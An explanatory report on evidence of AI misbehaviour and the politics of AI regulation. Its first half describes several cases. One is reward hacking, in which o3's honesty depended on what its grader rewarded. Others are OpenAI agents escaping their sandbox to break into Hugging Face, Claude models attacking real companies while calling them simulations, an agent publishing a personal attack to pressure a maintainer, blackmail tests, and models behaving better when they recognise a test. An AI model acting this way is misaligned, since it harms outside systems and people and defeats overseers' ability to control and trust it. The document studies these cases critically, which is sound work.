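| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The version from late in training also responded strongly to the grader's preferences in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

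Deliberately training models to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers compared two open-weight models with versions trained to cheat, this time testing them on a harmless choice of programming style. The training raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so a model that OpenAI sells might behave better. The increase was also smaller and less certain in two of the four main programming tests. To check their method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but in three of four tests it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader.

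### Break-ins at real companies

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and unable to communicate with each other, but they turned a shared software server into a message board, reached the internet and looked for answers on Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

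OpenAI attributes much of this to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

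LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked is only partly right. OpenAI had asked them to break into a practice target, but some of them attacked Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped over the same concern, then continued when a third agent posted permission on the message board. Some agents refused to take part.

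Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), but the agents had left their first message in May.

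The agents were running without many of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers. In a later test, the company found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this way. This is more reassuring for ChatGPT users than for people worried about what happens inside AI companies. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, it had also described a separate incident in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

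Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises in which the instructions stated there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four.

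In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as an honest mistake, but its researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that allowed it to continue. The company found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

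Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported another incident in August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

All these incidents took place during tests. Lynch and colleagues describe a well-publicised case from ordinary use, in which an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a human maintainer turned the change down, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. The agent's owner could give it a personality and standing instructions, so some of the hostility may have come from a person. One case is also not enough to establish how often agents behave like this.

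### What chimpanzees have to do with it

The most thorough criticism of the experiments is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute. They think that AI might one day scheme against people by secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share. But they compare the research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

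Those attempts began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Researchers who lived with the apes collected such moments and rarely asked how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and he seemed to have learned to keep signing until food arrived. After these findings, funding for the field collapsed.

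Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in AI research, beginning with its reliance on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser.

The critics also fault some studies for poor comparisons. In one study, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, then presented the results as a warning about models that hide their abilities. The models may only have been following instructions. In other experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and are alarmed when it sometimes follows the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert but have read that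 another is better. If it sometimes recommended the other, nobody would consider it a threat to humanity.

They similarly object to the blackmail test because the researchers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The test showed that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to describing models as if they had human motives. One paper on models that behave differently in training, for example, uses the word "pretending" and its variants 137 times. They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a convincing gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

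These criticisms are strong against anyone who treats the 96% blackmail rate as a forecast. They are weaker against the o3 experiment, which compared two copies of the same model under opposite conditions, and against the break-ins, because nobody wrote a story to make the agents attack Hugging Face. The actor comparison still helps with prediction, since a system playing a role may stop when the role changes. But Hugging Face's computers were just as exposed whether or not the agents wanted anything.

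### Traps that nobody meant to set

In response to the charge that such experiments entrap models, Amodei argues that ordinary training may accidentally contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only in hindsight. The cheating experiment supports his view because it used training environments that Anthropic had really used, although the researchers had taught the model about the cheats beforehand.

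The 2026 incidents are better support because they are harder to dismiss as contrived. OpenAI gave agents tasks that no model had solved and a flawed sandbox, but it was not trying to study how they behave when they can't succeed. Anthropic's contractor left an internet connection open by mistake.

Fiction may also trigger harmful behavior by accident. Anthropic has traced the blackmail partly to stories about evil AI in its model's training data, according to The Next Web. This fits the view that the model was acting out a familiar plot. It is also a reason for concern, because developers can't remove every such plot from training data.

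Amodei suspects there are a vast number of such traps, but that is a guess. The incidents show that some exist and that companies missed them, but not how many remain or whether any could lead to a catastrophe.

### When a model recognises a test

If a model can recognise tests, they may understate or overstate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests it takes. If it behaves perfectly in those but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real, testers will measure a rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%. If it instead misbehaves in 40% of the tests it recognises, because it is playing along with the scenario, and always behaves well when it treats a situation as real, testers will measure a rate of 32% even though the model would do no harm in real use.

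There are signs that AI models behave better when they think they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which its reasoning treated the scenario as real, and in about 7% of those in which it treated the scenario as a test. Amodei also reports that a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it treat a test as real. In both cases, an ordinary test would have understated how badly the model could behave.

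By contrast, Anthropic's re-creation of its hacking incidents may overstate the danger. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, but whenever it did, its reasoning described the systems or the people in them as fake, which they were. In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered most and also wrote most often that it might be in a test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models chose what users wanted because they expected the test to reward it.

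In the Mythos 5 incident, the model attacked a real system that it described as simulated. A model that has practised on thousands of imaginary companies may treat a real one as another exercise, so harmful behaviour can't always be dismissed as play-acting when the model recognises the test.

### Whether training can fix it

Some misbehaviour responds well to training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. A good score on a familiar test is therefore weak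 evidence that a developer has fixed the underlying problem.

That finding appeared in May. By the end of July, Anthropic had learned that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, which its pre-release checks had not predicted. Newer models do better. In the re-created hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In separate programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The program running these tests tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the improvement is more informative than the exact rates.

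### What is settled and what is not

The evidence is now good enough to reject the claim that AI systems do only what their developers intend. It doesn't establish that unintended behaviour would persist, spread or cause a catastrophe.

A system would be persistent if it kept pursuing an unwanted aim after its task had ended. Anthropic saw no sign of this in its incidents. Some of OpenAI's agents came somewhat closer when they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. But they did so within a single test, and nobody has shown that they would have continued outside it.

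Agents did adopt unwanted goals from one another through the message board. But they were all working on the same test, so this doesn't show that such goals would spread to agents doing unrelated jobs.

A catastrophe would also require people to be unable to stop the system. OpenAI began shutting down the test once its security team understood what was happening, but by then the agents had been in other companies' systems for days. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and is responding mainly with stronger security, monitoring and training. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary. Both sides can explain the same facts, one as a series of fixable mistakes and the other as an early sign of a problem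 that fixes won't contain.

### Forecasters who barely moved

More discussion may not settle the matter. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists in AI or related fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. After weeks of debate, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group's typical final estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%.

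The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. The groups agreed on much of what would happen by 2030 and differed mainly about the decades after that. Their forecasts for the next thousand years, however, were close. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

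The researchers asked both groups which events before 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, the researchers expected that learning whether evaluators had found this would close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. The 2026 incidents don't meet this standard. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, but Anthropic doesn't report that it copied itself or resisted shutdown.

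Some other observations should move people more, if they are willing to say so in advance.

| Question | Should make sceptics more worried | Should make advocates less worried |
|---|---|---|
| Does it happen in ordinary use? | Repeated cases with normal safeguards, on tasks the agent could have done honestly | Large searches of ordinary use, checked by outsiders, that find almost none |
| Does it persist? | A model that pursues the same unwanted aim in unrelated tasks, or after retraining | Training that still works in new situations and on more capable models |
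| Does it spread? | Agents doing unrelated jobs that adopt harmful aims from one another | Agents that reliably refuse unauthorised requests from other agents |
| Can people stop it? | A system that keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down | Security teams that quickly stop realistic staged escapes without advance warning |
| Can tests be trusted? | Models that pass strict audits and then cause serious harm | Auditors who reliably find flaws that other researchers have hidden in a model |

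AI companies hold most of the data needed to answer these questions. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, but it did so alone, and its first explanation of the incidents turned out to be too generous. It has since agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

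## How much opposition to expect

Companies that would have to pay to comply with a safety law have more reason to attend hearings on it than the people it would protect. Amodei told advocates to be pragmatic about how much opposition to expect, and two political science theories help estimate it.

### Who organises, and why

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A member of a large group benefits from a new law whether or not she helped pass it, and her help would hardly change the outcome, so she leaves the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make it worth paying for the whole campaign.

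The illustrative disclosure law from the earlier cost comparison fits this pattern. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the law's benefit over ten years is about $6 for each American, while each of six developers pays $50 million. A developer facing that cost can hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will write to a senator for a $6 benefit.

Olson's theory explains the companies' behaviour better than the advocates'. It implies that almost nobody would pay for AI safety campaigns, yet Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and others have paid for many. Olson conceded that his theory was less useful for explaining groups that people support out of conviction. The advocates also benefit from having a few very rich supporters, since a handful of donors can organise almost as easily as a handful of companies.

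In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on nearly everyone.

| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Majoritarian politics | Social Security pensions |
| Nearly everyone | A few | Client politics | Import quotas that raise the price of sugar |
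| A few | A few others | Interest-group politics | Labour law, which sets unions against employers |
| A few | Nearly everyone | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety standards |

A frontier safety law looks most like a car safety law, because a few companies pay for it and everyone else becomes slightly safer. Wilson thought such laws needed a political entrepreneur, someone who uses a scandal or a disaster to get the attention of people who would otherwise not get involved. For car safety, that person was the campaigner Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book on dangerous designs helped persuade Congress to pass a federal safety law the next year. Advocates of AI rules can cite the break-in at Hugging Face, but it hurt nobody, while Nader could cite tens of thousands of road deaths a year.

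People who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture would classify safety laws differently, as client politics, because they think Anthropic gains while its competitors and customers bear the costs. Wilson's scheme depends on who actually bears the costs, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about how to classify a law.

### What each kind of rule should provoke

A company can justify spending up to the cost of a rule multiplied by how much its spending lowers the rule's chance of passing. Suppose a campaign can lower that chance by 10 percentage points. If a disclosure law would cost a developer $50 million over a decade, the developer can justify spending up to $5 million to fight it. If required approval before release would delay sales at a cost of $500 million a year, or $5 billion over the decade, it can justify spending up to $500 million. A halt might destroy most of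 the value of a developer worth $500 billion, which would justify spending up to $50 billion. No company would spend that much on politics, but the potential loss would justify any amount it was likely to spend.

The rules also differ in who else has a stake in them. A disclosure law gives few people outside the frontier developers a reason to oppose it. Mandatory testing hurts customers who have to wait for new models, but it also gives a small group, the evaluators who would earn fees, a strong interest in the law. That brings testing somewhat closer to interest-group politics.

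A halt would hurt far more people. Chipmakers, construction firms and shareholders would lose money, and many people would miss out on better tools at work. Advocates would therefore face opposition from ordinary voters as well as lobbyists. They would also gain some allies, such as people who do not want a data centre next door. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but people who vote against a local data centre do not necessarily support a halt to AI.

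These sums leave out opponents' fear that stricter rules will follow. By these sums, six developers together should spend no more than about $30 million to fight the disclosure law, yet one political group that opposes strict regulation started with about $100 million. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, told NOTUS that for the donors this was in some sense a venture capital investment, because the returns could be trillions. If opponents see disclosure as the first step towards required approval or a halt, they will fight it much harder than its cost alone would justify.

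### What happened to four laws

In the four most prominent fights, companies and their allies argued mainly about cost, open models and overlapping rules.

| Law | Who lobbied against it | Main arguments | What changed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, several members of Congress | Harm to start-ups and open models; a matter for Congress | No new state agency, no perjury penalty, less power to sue before harm occurs | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
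| California SB 53 | California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups | Large fines for paperwork errors; thresholds based on company size | No outside audits; highest fine down from $10 million to $1 million | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | AI Alliance, R Street Institute and allied groups | Liability for modified open models; cost of compliance | No ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; highest fine down from $30 million to $3 million | Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026 |
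| EU AI Act (delay) | Heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral | Unclear and overlapping rules; loss of competitiveness | The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months | Frontier-model duties took effect on schedule in August 2025 |

The American record fits the theory fairly well. SB 1047, RAISE and SB 53 each met the most resistance over their most expensive duties. SB 1047 kept its ban on unreasonably risky releases and failed. The other two became law, but RAISE lost a similar ban and SB 53 lost its audit requirement. Illinois then passed an audit requirement in July 2026, so states can now pass stricter rules than they could before.

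Lobbying was probably not the only cause of these changes. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because of its size threshold, though he had certainly heard from the industry. Sponsors also ask for more than they expect to get, so they may have included some of the duties they gave up as bargaining chips. California's legislature passed the bill despite opposition from three of the largest AI developers, but the veto was enough to stop it. Opponents need to stop a bill only once, whether in committee, on the floor or at the governor's desk.

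In Europe, the thousands of businesses that use high-risk systems won a delay more easily than the few developers of frontier models, although Olson would expect the opposite. This was partly because those businesses include some of Europe's largest manufacturers, which governments listen to. The Commission also had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

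Mistral, a French developer of frontier models, also opposed strict rules. During the final negotiations in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation of such models, partly to protect European companies like Mistral. A government may therefore side with a company because it wants a national champion. Neither Olson's sums nor Wilson's table accounts well for this kind of opposition.

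### A divided industry

Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent of state safety laws. It invests in hundreds of start-ups, many of which build on other companies' models, so it gains when those models are cheap and free of restrictions. Its founders became the largest donors to the campaign against strict regulation.

Meta has also resisted regulation. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. The same year, Meta set up its own political committees to spend on elections in the states, where legislators were writing most of the American rules.

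Google has been quieter since the fight over SB 1047, but OpenAI has changed the most. After that fight, its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the main pro-industry political group. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of the same size, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. In an article on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy organisation, Brad Carson, who leads the rival network, credits his own side's pressure for OpenAI's growing distance from the group. Carson has an obvious reason to claim the credit, and the revolt may have mattered more, because OpenAI can't easily replace the employees involved.

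Anthropic has been the friendliest of the five to regulation, but its leaked federal bill showed that a company can support regulation in general and still seek mild terms in a particular law.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France's president Emmanuel Macron launched, revealed a similar split. On November 9, 2026, ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with six countries, including France and Canada. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company gives up little by signing, so Google's and Meta's absence is stronger evidence of their positions than the signatures are of the other companies' positions.

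Three weeks later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on a series of limits and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Brockman was calling for limits on superintelligence in the same year that the group he had helped to fund spent millions against the co-author of a disclosure law. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer limits that the labs set for themselves to rules that New York sets.

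OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of eight predicts the next word as well, on average, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

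Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures, which labs rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he doubted perplexity would make a good limit, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve problems. If two labs trained models to the same perplexity and one then did ten times as much reinforcement learning, both would be within the limit, though one model might be far better at hacking. Kaplan also thought labs could easily game the measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

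In the exchange, two leading developers publicly accepted that there should be limits on how fast capabilities grow, which advocates could not point to in 2024. This does not show that either developer would support a regulator with the power to enforce those limits. A company willing to slow down if its rivals do may still resist a law that lets officials decide when it must slow down.

### The money on each side

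American companies and their executives can also try to influence who gets elected to the legislature. They do this mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, began in August 2025. It was modeled on the crypto industry's 2024 campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). That year, the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent heavily to defeat critics such as Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and to help friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. It spends through two committees, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each.

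Public First, the network that Carson leads, wants stronger safeguards and also has a committee for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", as the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic barred the use of the money on elections, but a gift that pays for a nonprofit's educational work lets it spend other donations on campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that was spending heavily on Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

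Neither side is fully open about its money. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted early in the campaign that nobody had disclosed the original source of Public First's super PAC money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

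### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from $29 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. The best figure for both sides' spending on congressional races is $79 million across 68 seats. It comes from the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, and appears in Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

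The $250 million figure from White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes $170 million for crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. At the low end, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found just over $29 million by late October, counting only direct spending by groups that favour the industry.

Other totals measure money raised. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that AI-focused super PACs on both sides had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million of it on federal races. The August figure is smaller, probably because it leaves out affiliated nonprofits and some promised gifts. The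 post on the Effective Altruism Forum put the sector's total at about $185 million. Counts limited to Congress leave out money for state elections, such as Meta's.

Advocates may have outspent the industry on candidates. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on congressional races by mid-October, while Rouhandeh puts the other side's spending at $29 million. The gap may be smaller than that, because the two counts use different methods and the $48 million includes gifts from individual researchers. In July Axios still described the safety groups as far behind in fundraising, but the industry chose not to spend much of the larger sum it had.

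Even the $79 million from AI groups was only about 2% of the $4.0 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026). These groups could have a large effect on a single primary but very little nationally.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, and was far behind the leading candidates. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that becoming the industry's first target helped Bores at the start, because it brought him attention that a little-known candidate could not have bought.

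According to Sataua, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him by the June vote, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) gives a combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks, about $2 million less, perhaps because he counted fewer affiliates or used different filings. All outside groups together spent more than $40 million, the most in any House primary that year.

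Bores lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher, even though groups that backed Bores because of AI spent nearly twice as much as those that opposed him because of it, so spending alone did not decide the race. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future replaced one advocate of regulation with another. Carson called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory for the safety movement, which had shown that it could raise money. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Neither man is a neutral judge, but the industry's heavy spending did make an obscure state law famous.

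In most other primaries, the networks seldom mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but never named AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 showing it, and Gober won the nomination. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups promised Democratic voters that the candidates they backed would fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026). Such advertisements can help a friendly candidate, but they are not evidence that voters agree with the groups about AI.

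### Safe seats and contested seats

Both networks did well in the primaries. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

A group can easily produce such a record by giving modest sums to candidates who are already likely to win, even if its money changes nothing. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy and shows how it worked for Fairshake, a crypto group, in 2026. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

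After June, the AI groups mostly stayed out of close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million in cash. It ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The table gives results from several of the competitive races in Sataua's list. The sums cover the whole election cycle, including the primaries.

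| Race | Candidate | Supported by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future and a data-centre group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
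| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

Hashim wrote that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered, but Sataua's list of close races also included Montana and Florida. South Carolina was the group's biggest loss. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the industry's money and called her "Data Center Darline".

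Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Of the candidates in the table, the Florida Democrat won with industry money, and the Florida Republican lost despite money from the safety side. The only Republican in the table to win, Ricketts, faced an independent. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six of its races, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which also says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. Before the vote, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicted that no candidate would be able to credibly claim to have won or lost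 because of AI.

### What the money bought

A group can lose elections and still get what it wants from Congress. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates who might take a side.

That message can be cheap to send. Leading the Future's $8.1 million against Bores comes to about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress. Suppose a member thinks that sponsoring a strict bill gives her a 10% chance of becoming the next target, and that being the target would lower her chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers her chance of re-election by one point. That is a small risk, but one sponsor among thirty also gets little of the credit, so it may be enough to stop her from sponsoring the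 bill, and her decision wouldn't show up in any election result.

Fear of this kind has already brought new money to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving to candidates because he did not want a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to frighten politicians into silence. Other donors gave similar reasons, and they also remembered the crypto industry's success. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and in July 2025 Congress passed the industry's long-sought law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, with votes from both parties. Crypto also had a friendly president, so the spending may be only part of the reason the law passed.

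There is little evidence that the super PAC Leading the Future has deterred legislators from regulating AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after the group targeted Bores. Illinois passed its audit law in the summer of 2026, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the month after Bores lost. But the record doesn't include bills that legislators never wrote, and Hochul's amendments made RAISE milder. She may have been responding to the super PAC, to the companies' ordinary lobbying or to California's example, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

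Researchers could test for the effect on untargeted legislators more directly by comparing members in safe and competitive seats who had supported similar bills before August 2025, to see whether those in competitive seats became quieter afterwards. They could also check whether legislators withdrew their names or weakened clauses after meeting with the networks. Counting wins and losses can't measure this effect, because the groups chose most of their races for being easy to win, a national swing decided many of the rest, and the members who mattered most may never have been the target of an advertisement.

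Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November, and White thinks crypto's losses have similarly weakened its hold. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. The group now says that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate and that people serious about safety should build a broad coalition. That could be an offer to bargain or a reminder that 41 senators can block a bill. Members with competitive seats in 2028 will have to judge which it is when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors reintroduce the bill in 2027.

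## Whether larger demands provoke a backlash

Advocates might face less opposition if they made smaller demands. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the "least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue culturally polarised and therefore gridlocked. By 2025, he writes, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions.

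Amodei does not name anyone, but two candidates are obvious, both from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in Time that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

The claim covers both the tone of advocates and the size of their demands, which can vary independently. The open letter made a large demand in fairly calm language, while the statement on extinction that AI leaders signed in May 2023 was alarming but did not ask for any particular law. If tone caused the backlash, advocates could keep their demands and change their language, but this would not help much if the size of the demands caused it.

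### Money, a new government and hostility to mild proposals

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's account of the backlash a "false narrative". He thinks the backlash came mainly from a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, helped by people's tendency to dismiss a warning when the disaster doesn't come quickly. He concedes that the pause letter was a mistake and that several model bills set their computing thresholds too low. But he says that every important cause has people who overreach, and that most AI safety advocates have been very restrained.

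Amodei's essay partly supports him. Amodei writes that even the simplest measures struggle to pass because there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made from AI. His examples are export controls on chips and judicious regulation, which he says American policymakers have largely rejected. If the money at stake is enough to block even those measures, extreme rhetoric may not have made much difference.

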